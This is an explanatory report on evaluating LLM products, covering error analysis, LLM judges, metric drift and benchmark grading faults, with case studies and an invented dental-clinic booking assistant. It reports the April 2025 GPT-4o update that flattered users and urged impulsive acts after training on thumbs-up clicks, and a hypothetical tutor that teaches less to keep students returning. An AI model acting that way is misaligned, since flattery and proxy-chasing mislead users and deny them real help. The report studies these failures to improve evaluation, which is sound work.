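# Why automated metrics do not fix a weak AI product process: error analysis, reading outputs and criteria drift

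## What product evaluation is, and the claim that metrics cannot rescue it

Product evaluation means finding out whether software does what its makers and users want. For products that run on a large language model (LLM), such as support chatbots and coding assistants, practitioners call it "evals". Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught the subject to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, define it in *What are AI Evals?* (2025) as the systematic measurement of quality. The term is broad enough to cover both a line of code that checks a date and a five-week experiment on tens of millions of customers.

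Older software needed less evaluation. A hotel website with a calendar and a list of cities accepts only inputs that its engineers foresaw, so they can write a test for nearly every path. O'Reilly's *evals are not all you need* contrasts such a site with a chat assistant for the same hotels. Guests phrase their requests however they like, the model may give different answers to the same request, and a wrong answer produces no error message. At 5,000 conversations a day, a 95% success rate still leaves 250 failures daily, and nobody can read all 5,000 to find them. So teams automate some of the checking, and the argument is over what that automation can do on its own.

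### Traces, evaluators and metrics

The rest of this report uses an invented example, a dental clinic with an assistant that books appointments by text message. When a patient writes, the assistant looks up free times in the clinic's calendar, offers one, enters the booking and confirms it. The clinic's figures are also made up.

A trace, also called a transcript, is the full record of one exchange, including the patient's messages, the calendar lookups and the assistant's replies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome. For example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) might end its trace by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

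An evaluator is any automatic procedure that grades an output. The simplest is a code check, which uses ordinary program logic. For example, it can look up the confirmed time in the clinic's calendar and fail the trace if no appointment is there. Code checks cost little to run and give the same verdict every time, but they are poor at judging qualities such as tone, and they can reject a good answer that takes an unexpected form. In those cases teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs against written instructions. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, by the machine-learning engineer Eugene Yan, describes three ways to set one up: the judge can score a single reply, pick the better of two replies, or compare a reply with a reference answer. Picking between two replies works better for subjective qualities such as tone, while scoring a single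 reply suits more objective ones such as faithfulness.

In this field, faithfulness means only how well the material supplied to the model supports the model's output. A reply that copies an out-of-date price list word for word is faithful but incorrect.

A metric is a number computed from many grades or events, such as the share of traces that pass the calendar check. A criterion is one standard that an output must meet, such as "states the date and time of the appointment", and a rubric is a written set of criteria. O'Reilly notes that a metric like helpfulness has no defined meaning without a rubric. For example, a helpful support bot is brief, while a helpful legal assistant goes through every nuance.

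### Before release and after it

Before a release, a team runs the product on a stored set of inputs and grades the results. Because a model's output varies between runs, grading a single run proves little. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed). A patient who uses such an agent to book three check-ups will more likely than not hit a problem.

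After release, the team monitors the product by having evaluators grade a sample of live traces and by watching error counts and delays. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) says that tests before release catch failures the team already knows about, while monitoring finds new ones. Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* reserves the word "guardrail" for a separate, fast check that sits between the model and the user and can block a reply.

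Users can also report problems, with a thumbs-down button or a call to reception, but few do, and those who do rarely explain what went wrong. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build LLM products, and 17 described collecting user feedback. One, who worked on legal research, complained that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of many possible failures occurred. Another, who worked on voice control for cars, recalled test sessions in which the engineers saw a bug but the user was delighted.

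An A/B test measures behaviour rather than opinions. The team assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares what happens. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a viewing service whose LLM judge already agreed well with human graders on short explanations of why the service recommended a title. The team still ran a five-week A/B test, because explanations can meet every quality standard and fail to help the viewer. Sessions in which a member found something to play rose by 0.3% relative to the group that saw no explanations, a small effect that the team considered meaningful at its scale.

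A/B tests are slow and need a lot of traffic, but a judge's agreement with human graders is not enough reason to skip them, as Schultzberg (2026) explains in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*. Suppose a judge grades whether a customer-support agent's replies resolve tickets under company policy, while the company wants customers to need no human help and not come back within seven days. The judge could agree with human graders on every reply, and a change that raises its scores might still leave the number of returning customers the same. To skip the A/B test safely, a team needs a record of many past changes in which gains in judged quality predicted gains in resolved cases. Such a record may be hard to get. GitHub's Copilot team compared five sets of offline tests with A/B results for 20 candidate models, and *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports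 no validated way to rank online performance from the offline scores.

### Benchmarks test the model

Much public discussion of evals is about public benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks such as graduate-level science questions. Model companies publish the scores with each release. Husain and Shankar use the example of an agent that cancels orders to show how little a company can learn about its own product from these scores. The agent's makers need to know whether it picks the right order and whether it waits for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. Benchmarks are run without access to the company's systems, so a high score is hardly evidence on either point.

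Another difference is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts, whereas in live use the user and the model generate the prompts between them, as *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes. If the clinic's assistant asks a clumsy question, the patient may send back a confused answer, which the assistant then has to deal with. A stored list of patients' opening messages doesn't include these replies.

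Practitioners seem to have reached the same view from experience. Some of those van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in early 2025 used leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a full benchmark suite to evaluate a product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

### Yan's argument

Suppose the clinic's team has installed a ready-made evaluation package. LLM judges grade the assistant's conversations, and the dashboard shows an average helpfulness of 4.6 out of 5 and a faithfulness of 0.94. Over the same weeks, patient complaints have been rising. The team does not know why, and its first idea is to add another metric.

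In notes from an advice session, *Evals* (2024), Husain describes the developer of a text-message service for people who look after relatives. The developer was already tracking coherence, fluency and relevance, but was unsure which part of the application to evaluate. Husain asked whether a score rising from 3.72 one day to 4.2 the next would mean the system had improved, and said there was no way to know.

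In the April 2025 essay *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, Yan argues against ideas like the clinic team's. Adding another tool, metric or judge, Yan says, sidesteps the real work of applying the scientific method to a product. The team first reads the inputs and outputs, watches what users do with them, and finds where the product fails. It then labels examples as passes or failures, prioritizing problem cases and aiming for about half of each, to build a data set for targeted checks. Next it forms a hypothesis about the cause, perhaps that the search step fetches the wrong documents or that the model struggles with conflicting instructions. It then runs an experiment, such as trying a new prompt or a different model, with a baseline for comparison and a decision in advance about which result would count against the hypothesis. Finally, it measures whether the defects became rarer.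 If they did, the team keeps the change. If not, it returns to the errors and tries again.

People first label a sample of outputs, and the team adjusts the LLM judge until its grades agree with those labels. The judge can then grade more outputs than any person could. Evaluators therefore "amplify our existing annotation and feedback processes", as Yan puts it, and a team that reviews no outputs has nothing for them to amplify. The clinic's judges grade every conversation by the standard that the package's developers wrote into the instructions, and nobody at the clinic has compared that standard with what patients want.

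The reasoning is sound within its limits, but Yan offers it as a practitioner's opinion and doesn't compare teams that followed the cycle with teams that bought a tool. The cycle also doesn't establish that a person must do the observing and labelling. Yan assumes this while admitting that people do it imperfectly. In a follow-up, *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (2025), Yan writes that human annotators can miss up to half of the defects because of fatigue after looking at hundreds of samples.

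### Three versions of the claim

"Metrics will not save the product" can mean that metrics are useless, that they need human review before anyone should trust them, or that a team should read some outputs before turning to metrics. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, and the clinic's team would act differently depending on which one it accepted.

None of the writers cited here thinks metrics are useless or advises the clinic to stop measuring. Husain comes closest to that view. *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* (2026) calls dashboards of helpfulness, coherence and hallucination scores too generic to diagnose what is wrong with an application, but it recommends replacing them with better metrics, such as a count of the times an assistant failed to hand a customer over to a human. *Should I use "ready-to-use" evaluation metrics?* (2025) warns that ready-made scores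 create false confidence, but allows using them to find traces worth reading. Yan is openly fond of measurement. The follow-up describes a team that spent about four weeks on labels and evaluators while its stakeholders worried about the distraction. In the next two weeks the team ran dozens of experiments, which would have been impossible if people had needed to grade the outputs after every change.

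The claim that metrics need human review has the widest support. Anthropic's rule is that nobody takes a score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some of the traces. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, and after repairs and a less restrictive set-up the model scored 95%. The first score was far too low, whereas the clinic might fear that its own scores are too high, but the same check applies. Someone at the clinic would grade a sample of conversations by hand and compare the results with the judges' 4.6 and 0.94.

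Practitioners disagree about whether metrics should come second. Husain and Shankar hold that teams should use error analysis, which means reading traces and counting what went wrong, to decide which evaluators are worth writing. Asked whether teams should write evaluators before they build a feature, a practice known as eval-driven development, they answer "Generally no" because, they argue, nobody can anticipate what will break. Reading traces also changes the reader's own standards, an effect called criteria drift. Anthropic recommends eval-driven development, and so does Yan, in the same essay that starts its cycle with looking at data. Yan's two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile unless the early evaluators are a first statement of what success means that the team expects to revise.

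The camps differ less in practice than in their slogans. Anthropic suggests that a first test set should hold 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which somebody must already have noticed. Husain and Shankar accept an early evaluator when the team knows exactly what success looks like, as with a rule never to mention competitors. The camps disagree about how many of a product's problems its makers can foresee. The clinic's team could have written the calendar check before the first patient sent a text, but nobody can say whether it could also have foreseen the cause of the complaints until someone finds that cause.

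## How scores can look good while the product gets worse

The clinic's helpfulness score of 4.6 out of 5 could be accurate even if patients have good reason to complain, because the dashboard may have no metric for what is going wrong. If the assistant starts booking root canals into ten-minute slots, its messages will still be polite and clear, and judges that grade only helpfulness and faithfulness will score them as highly as before.

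An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose one conversation in twenty is with a patient who writes in Portuguese, and an update lowers the average score of those conversations from 4.6 to 2.0. If the other conversations still average 4.6, the overall average falls only to 4.47 (0.95 × 4.6 + 0.05 × 2.0), and a team could easily mistake that drop for an ordinary bad week.

The grader can also be wrong. An LLM judge might pass a confirmation with the wrong date, which makes the product look better than it is. A code check might make the product look worse than it is by failing a correct booking because the calendar stores "2 pm" and the check expects "14:00".

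A score can also become misleading over time. A team that can't measure quality directly picks a proxy, such as thumbs-up clicks, and changes the product to raise it. At first, most changes that earn more clicks are real improvements. Later, the team may find that the easiest way to earn more clicks is to please patients without helping them, for instance by agreeing that a toothache can wait. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

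All of this has happened to people who test AI systems for a living.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit example in which a user proposed selling excrement on a stick and the model called the idea genius. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to soften the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

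The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which also describes the testing before the launch. OpenAI runs each candidate model on stored test sets for personality and for skills such as maths and coding. Its safety tests mostly concern harm by malicious users. Experienced staff then spend time talking to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users get the new model in an A/B test, and OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This update generally did well on the stored tests, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable numbers and launched the update.

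No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. This complicates the dispute over eval-driven development, which is about how many failures a team can foresee, because OpenAI foresaw this failure and still had no test for it.

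OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks in training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

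If so, the A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem. Its measures included the same kind of clicks that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to score well. A larger test with the same measures would probably have produced the same favourable result with narrower error bars.

The thumbs-up signal's share of the blame is less certain than some accounts suggest. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* interprets the episode as a system learning to please the customer immediately instead of helping. OpenAI is more cautious, noting that the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, which would be needed to settle the question.

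A company can drift towards a proxy through A/B tests alone, though more slowly than by training on a reward signal. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes a hypothetical tutor that teaches less in each session so that the student returns more often. It also notes that each A/B test supplies only one bit of information, whether to adopt the change. A reward signal, by contrast, acts on responses throughout training. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, but that it also looks at whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are an ambiguous measure, because people may come back to a flattering assistant as well as a useful one.

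The case gives only limited support for trusting human judgment over metrics. The testers noticed something that the metrics didn't show, and OpenAI concedes that it should have paid closer attention. But they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they feel uneasy about most updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

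Some early warnings came from outside OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These emails came before the April update, so they were not evidence about it, but the company might have learned which behaviour to test for by reading such conversations.

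After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative or A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, offer some updates to volunteers first, improve its stored tests and A/B tests, and publish known limitations with each update.

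*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, rightly objects that a test for sycophancy does nothing about the next failure that nobody has listed. OpenAI also committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals, though it didn't say how strong testers' unease has to be to block a launch. The commentary is therefore too harsh when it finds no specific commitment not to repeat the bad decision.

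### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Shipped | Undone or fixed | What internal checks showed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much less waiting on most tasks |
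| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | No sign of the bug in code review, tests or staff use |
| New instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | 20 April | No regressions in several weeks of testing |

Anthropic seems to have had accurate metrics but still chosen the wrong default reasoning effort for Claude Code. At higher effort the model thinks for longer and generally gets better results, but some users had complained that it thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests found that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster, so Anthropic made medium the default and explained why inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and the company reversed the change after more complaints.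 The tests had measured intelligence and waiting time, but not how much intelligence users were willing to give up for speed.

The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. The product keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history so that the reasons for earlier edits are available at later turns. Processing a long history is expensive unless the server still holds a stored copy, called a cache, which it discards after a period of inactivity. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, since the cache would be gone by then anyway. Instead, the code cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic believes the bug also caused separate complaints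 about usage limits running out too fast, because each shortened request missed the cache.

The bug occurred only in sessions that had sat idle, and the three changes reached different users on different dates. Together, the effects looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but found them hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

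An earlier incident shows how an average can understate this sort of damage. In August and September 2025, a routing fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. According to Anthropic (2025), the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but about 30% of the Claude Code users active during the incident had at least one message misrouted. A dashboard that counted affected users would therefore have looked more alarming than one that counted affected requests. Some users fared much worse than others, because once one of their requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to follow. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%. Two other faults overlapped with this one, and InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. In a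 passage that Willison reproduces, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations failed to capture the decline users were reporting.

People also missed the caching bug, so it does not show that reading works better than measuring. The bug passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version missed it. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

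Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer Opus 4.7 model and had access to the related code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. Anthropic already knew there was a bug to find, and it doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms. Still, the trial is one example of an automated check finding a bug that several human reviewers had missed.

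The instruction to keep messages short is even harder to reconcile with a preference for reading outputs, because engineers found the problem with a broader set of automated tests. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing found no regressions. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did (a method called ablation) and used more evaluations than before. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

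Reading sessions would have been a poor way to measure a drop of that size. Suppose Claude Code had succeeded at 80% of tasks before the change and 77% after it. Reviewers would need to grade about 2,900 sessions of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A reader might notice sooner that the agent had stopped explaining its edits, but that alone wouldn't show that the code had got worse.

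Anthropic credits users with exposing the problems, and thanks those who sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. These users noticed faults by looking at real outputs, as advocates of reading recommend, but they were customers and they did it after release. The company plans to use both kinds of checking. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, every change to the product's standing instructions will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will reach users gradually.

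### A score that was too low

Scores can also make a system look worse than it is. A team that trusts such a score may reject a better model or spend weeks repairing an agent that works. Claude Opus 4.5's first score on CORE-Bench, 42%, was too low. The benchmark gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper and asks it to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's own team, breaks down the rise to 95%.

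About two thirds of the rise came from changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, rather than from grading. The team had run every model in the same scaffold to compare them fairly. When Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the score went from 42% to 78%. The team is unsure why. Its own scaffold had beaten Claude Code by almost ten points with the earlier Opus 4.1. The 42% was a fair measurement of Opus 4.5 in the team's scaffold, but it understated what the model could do in a better one.

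Faulty grading and a broken task account for the step from 78% to 95%. When the CORE-Bench team built the benchmark, it ran each task three times by hand and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, a range based on how much the three results varied. If the code returns the same number every time, the range shrinks to a single point, and an agent that reports the right result with slightly different rounding fails. The wording of other tasks allowed more than one valid interpretation, but the grader accepted only one. The team checked the answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them correct. It dropped a ninth task because the paper's data had disappeared from the web.

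These faults were much less apparent when the best agents scored around 20%. As agents improved, grader errors accounted for a growing share of the remaining failures. The team concludes that automatic grading worked for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, while the rest needed manual checks. This is good evidence for reading outputs, but the published corrections all concern faults that made the score too low. Rechecking only an agent's failures can raise its score but never lower it, so a full audit would also sample the passes.

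Benchmarks can contain faults that inflate a model's score. The same team mentions TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, which counted empty responses as successes. Anthropic describes another case at METR, which measures AI capabilities. Some of METR's tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

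OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found errors in both directions on a larger scale. The company used AI agents and experienced software engineers to audit the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests reject working solutions because they enforce details that the instructions never mention. Others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, so not every fault lowers its score. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that others adopt the benchmark.

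### Code that passes its tests and would still be rejected

Researchers can measure the gap between automatic grades and expert judgment by applying both to the same work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) does this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a fix, and the benchmark runs tests on it. In ordinary work, the project's maintainers would receive the fix as a pull request, or proposed change, and decide whether to merge it into the project's code.

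METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, without telling them where each one came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which suggests how much expert verdicts vary. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose fixes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

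After that adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that roughly half of the AI fixes that pass the tests would not be merged. Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

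The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human fixes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't account for this uncertainty. Even at 55%, the adjusted gap would be more than 15 points. A more serious limit is that the agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it notes that models newer than Sonnet 4.5 might do better.

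The size of the gap also depends on what reviewers demand. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of attempts at 18 tasks. METR staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. In the 2026 study, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

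The numbers are much smaller when only incorrect fixes count as failures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two studies that looked for incorrect fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. In one, an average of 7.8% of the passing fixes were wrong. In the other, 12.75% of 251 fixes by an older agent were wrong but passed. The models and samples differ from METR's, but a good part of the gap METR found probably comes from working code that maintainers still wouldn't want. At the clinic, every appointment could likewise be in the calendar even though a receptionist would have arranged half of them differently.

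Expert approval also has weaknesses as a measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which being merged was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. It also cites an analysis of 659,501 pull requests from 2014, in which a contributor's past dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

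Reviewers also care whether the author is an AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of reviewers said they were likely to accept a routine change that only added tests, without further explanation, if it had passed automatic checks and a human had written it. For an AI's change, the figure was 61.5%. Their caution may be justified, but it is a reason for studies to conceal the author. METR tried to do this, but acknowledges that its maintainers could sometimes have guessed.

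Experts can build part of their standard into an automatic grader if they spend enough time on it. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a Cognition benchmark for which open-source developers spent more than 40 hours on each task and defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects. Graders then apply tests and rubrics covering correctness, style and whether a change stays within its scope. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though this is its own figure for its own benchmark. The approach still fits Yan's view of evaluators as amplifiers, because the graders are built on extensive expert judgment.

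### Published failures are a selected sample

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to write about these failures after users had noticed them. A company has less reason to publish when a test stops a bad release, or when quality slips and nobody complains. The public record therefore leaves out many cases where metrics worked and probably some of the worst cases where they failed. The companies are also the main source for what caused each failure, and outsiders can't rerun the tests.

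For the same reason, the cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and has acknowledged one failure, but nobody outside the company has examined the other updates. METR's comparison does provide a rate, but only for fixes to three software projects. The clinic can't use any of this to estimate how likely its own 4.6 score is to be misleading.

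## How to read outputs and sort the failures

The clinic can learn what its 4.6 leaves out by doing an error analysis of its own conversations. Someone reads a sample, notes what went wrong in each conversation, groups the notes into failure modes (named, recurring ways the product goes wrong) and counts how often each mode occurs.

Two of these steps take their names from grounded theory, a research method from sociology. Writing free notes on each case is called open coding, and grouping the notes into categories is called axial coding. The method grew out of Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss's work on dying patients in hospitals in the 1960s. Grounded theorists collect interviews or field notes before forming a hypothesis, then derive categories from them. Product teams work in a similar way, but they want to list faults and count how often each occurs, while Glaser and Strauss wanted theories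 of human behaviour. Most grounded theorists don't apply statistics to their findings.

Counting failures by cause comes from earlier machine learning. An engineer training a program to recognize cats would go through a hundred pictures it got wrong, tally the likely reasons (a blurred photo, a dog that looks like a cat) and work on the most common one. Each picture had a correct label, so the engineer already knew which ones the program had gotten wrong. The clinic's conversations have no labels, so the reader has to decide what counts as a failure while reading them.

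Researchers now use the method on AI agents. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) cites a team that analyzed more than 150 traces by hand and identified 14 failure modes. But there is little evidence that error analysis improves products. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) bases a version of the procedure on one observational study and one method written by practitioners, neither of which is a controlled test. Jarmak still recommends it because it gives a team an auditable way to turn its own traces into things it can measure.

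### Drawing the sample

The clinic draws 100 of last month's conversations at random. Every conversation is equally likely to be picked, so the share that fail is a fair estimate of the month's failure rate. But many of the conversations will be fine, and a small batch can miss a rare problem.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, describe several ways to choose which traces to read. A team can use software to cluster conversations by content and read some from each cluster. It can also read extreme cases, such as the slowest replies, and traces that an existing evaluator flagged or users complained about. Each method has limits. The clusters depend on which features the software compares, and a slow reply may be a good one. An evaluator tends to flag the problems it can already detect, and many unhappy users never complain. Husain and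 Shankar therefore advise including some random traces in every batch to catch failures that the other methods miss.

Aimed samples are good for finding failures, but they don't show how common those failures are. Suppose the clinic reads 40 conversations that led to complaints and finds a wrong appointment time in 30. Three quarters of those conversations contain the error, but the sample doesn't show how often the assistant gets bookings wrong overall. Complaints also distort the ranking of problems, because some errors take longer to notice. A patient who turns up on the wrong day complains that morning, while a patient who wrongly believes that their insurance covers a crown won't know until the bill arrives.

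Oversampling small clusters causes a milder version of the same problem. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025), Husain and Shankar suggest taking extra traces from these clusters, which tend to contain unusual cases. Suppose 5% of the clinic's conversations are in Portuguese and the rest are in English, and the clinic reads 50 of each. If 30 of the Portuguese conversations and 18 of the English ones fail, the raw failure rate is 48%. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives 37% (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 36%).

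It is also a mistake to read only the traces that failed a check. Jarmak wants apparent successes in the sample too, particularly where the system skipped a verification step or succeeded only after an unexplained retry. Without them, "failure" comes to mean whatever the current evaluator can detect.

A team that hasn't launched has no traces, so it has to create some. Asking a model for "test questions" tends to produce bland, repetitive ones. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend listing the ways in which requests differ, combining them, and only then having a model write the messages. For the clinic, the dimensions might be the task (new booking, change, emergency), the state of the calendar (free slots or none) and the patient (an adult, a parent booking for a child, someone who writes in fragments). That gives 18 combinations. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*,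 Husain (2025) adds that the model should write only the patients' messages, never the assistant's replies, and that the team should check that each message triggers the intended situation. For example, the calendar must actually be full when the team tests a request with no free slots.

An opening message isn't enough when the patient has to answer questions along the way. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025), a set of notes from Husain and Shankar's course, records two suggestions for systems that need a human response partway through. A model can play the human, or the team can ask five people to run through the scenarios a dozen times each. Invented conversations can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because the team chose the mix. They are also least realistic in medical matters and for groups of users the model has little information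 about, which is where the clinic might want them most. Husain and Shankar would compare them with real conversations as soon as there are any.

### Reading and taking notes

The reader goes through each conversation from beginning to end with the clinic's calendar open. Without the calendar, a confirmation for the wrong dentist looks the same as a correct one. More generally, Husain and Shankar advise asking whether an appointment has been made rather than whether the tool call succeeded.

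People reading outputs don't need a list of criteria at this stage, and having one can do harm because they tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. (Reading also changes people's criteria, as the next section explains.) Their notes should cover anything that makes the product less useful, even if the model isn't to blame. For example, if patients keep asking where to park and the assistant has no way to find out, the notes should include that, even though the fix may be a line on the clinic's website.

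A useful note describes what happened. Husain's *Evals*, the advice session with the developer of a texting service for carers, includes a sample spreadsheet of such notes. One entry records that the assistant suggested respite care again without acknowledging that the subject had come up the week before. If the note had said only "bad memory", a colleague couldn't tell what happened, and neither could its author a week later. Vague notes also make failures hard to group. "Confusing reply" could refer to a wrong date or an unexplained abbreviation, and someone has to reopen the conversation to find out.

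Notes should also leave out causes. If a patient asks to come "a week on Thursday" and gets an appointment for this Thursday, the note should be "Booked this Thursday, patient wanted the one after", which the reader can see, rather than "Model can't do dates", which is a guess. Husain and Shankar find that people write better notes and get through more traces when they wait to look for causes until they have decided which problems to fix.

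Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. Strick van Linschoten gives about an hour for 100 traces, or 36 seconds each. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, spent 20 to 24 minutes on each of 170 failed agent runs, 62.5 hours in all. They marked every failure in traces that often had more than 30 steps, then worked out which one had made the run fail. A text conversation about a check-up is much closer to the first case, though 36 seconds leaves little time to look anything up in the calendar.

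### The first failure or every failure

Most failed conversations contain more than one failure. Suppose a booking assistant offers a patient the wrong Thursday. When the patient objects, the assistant apologizes, offers a wrong Friday, and then sends four paragraphs explaining its booking rules. A reader could log three failures, but the second and third might not have happened without the first.

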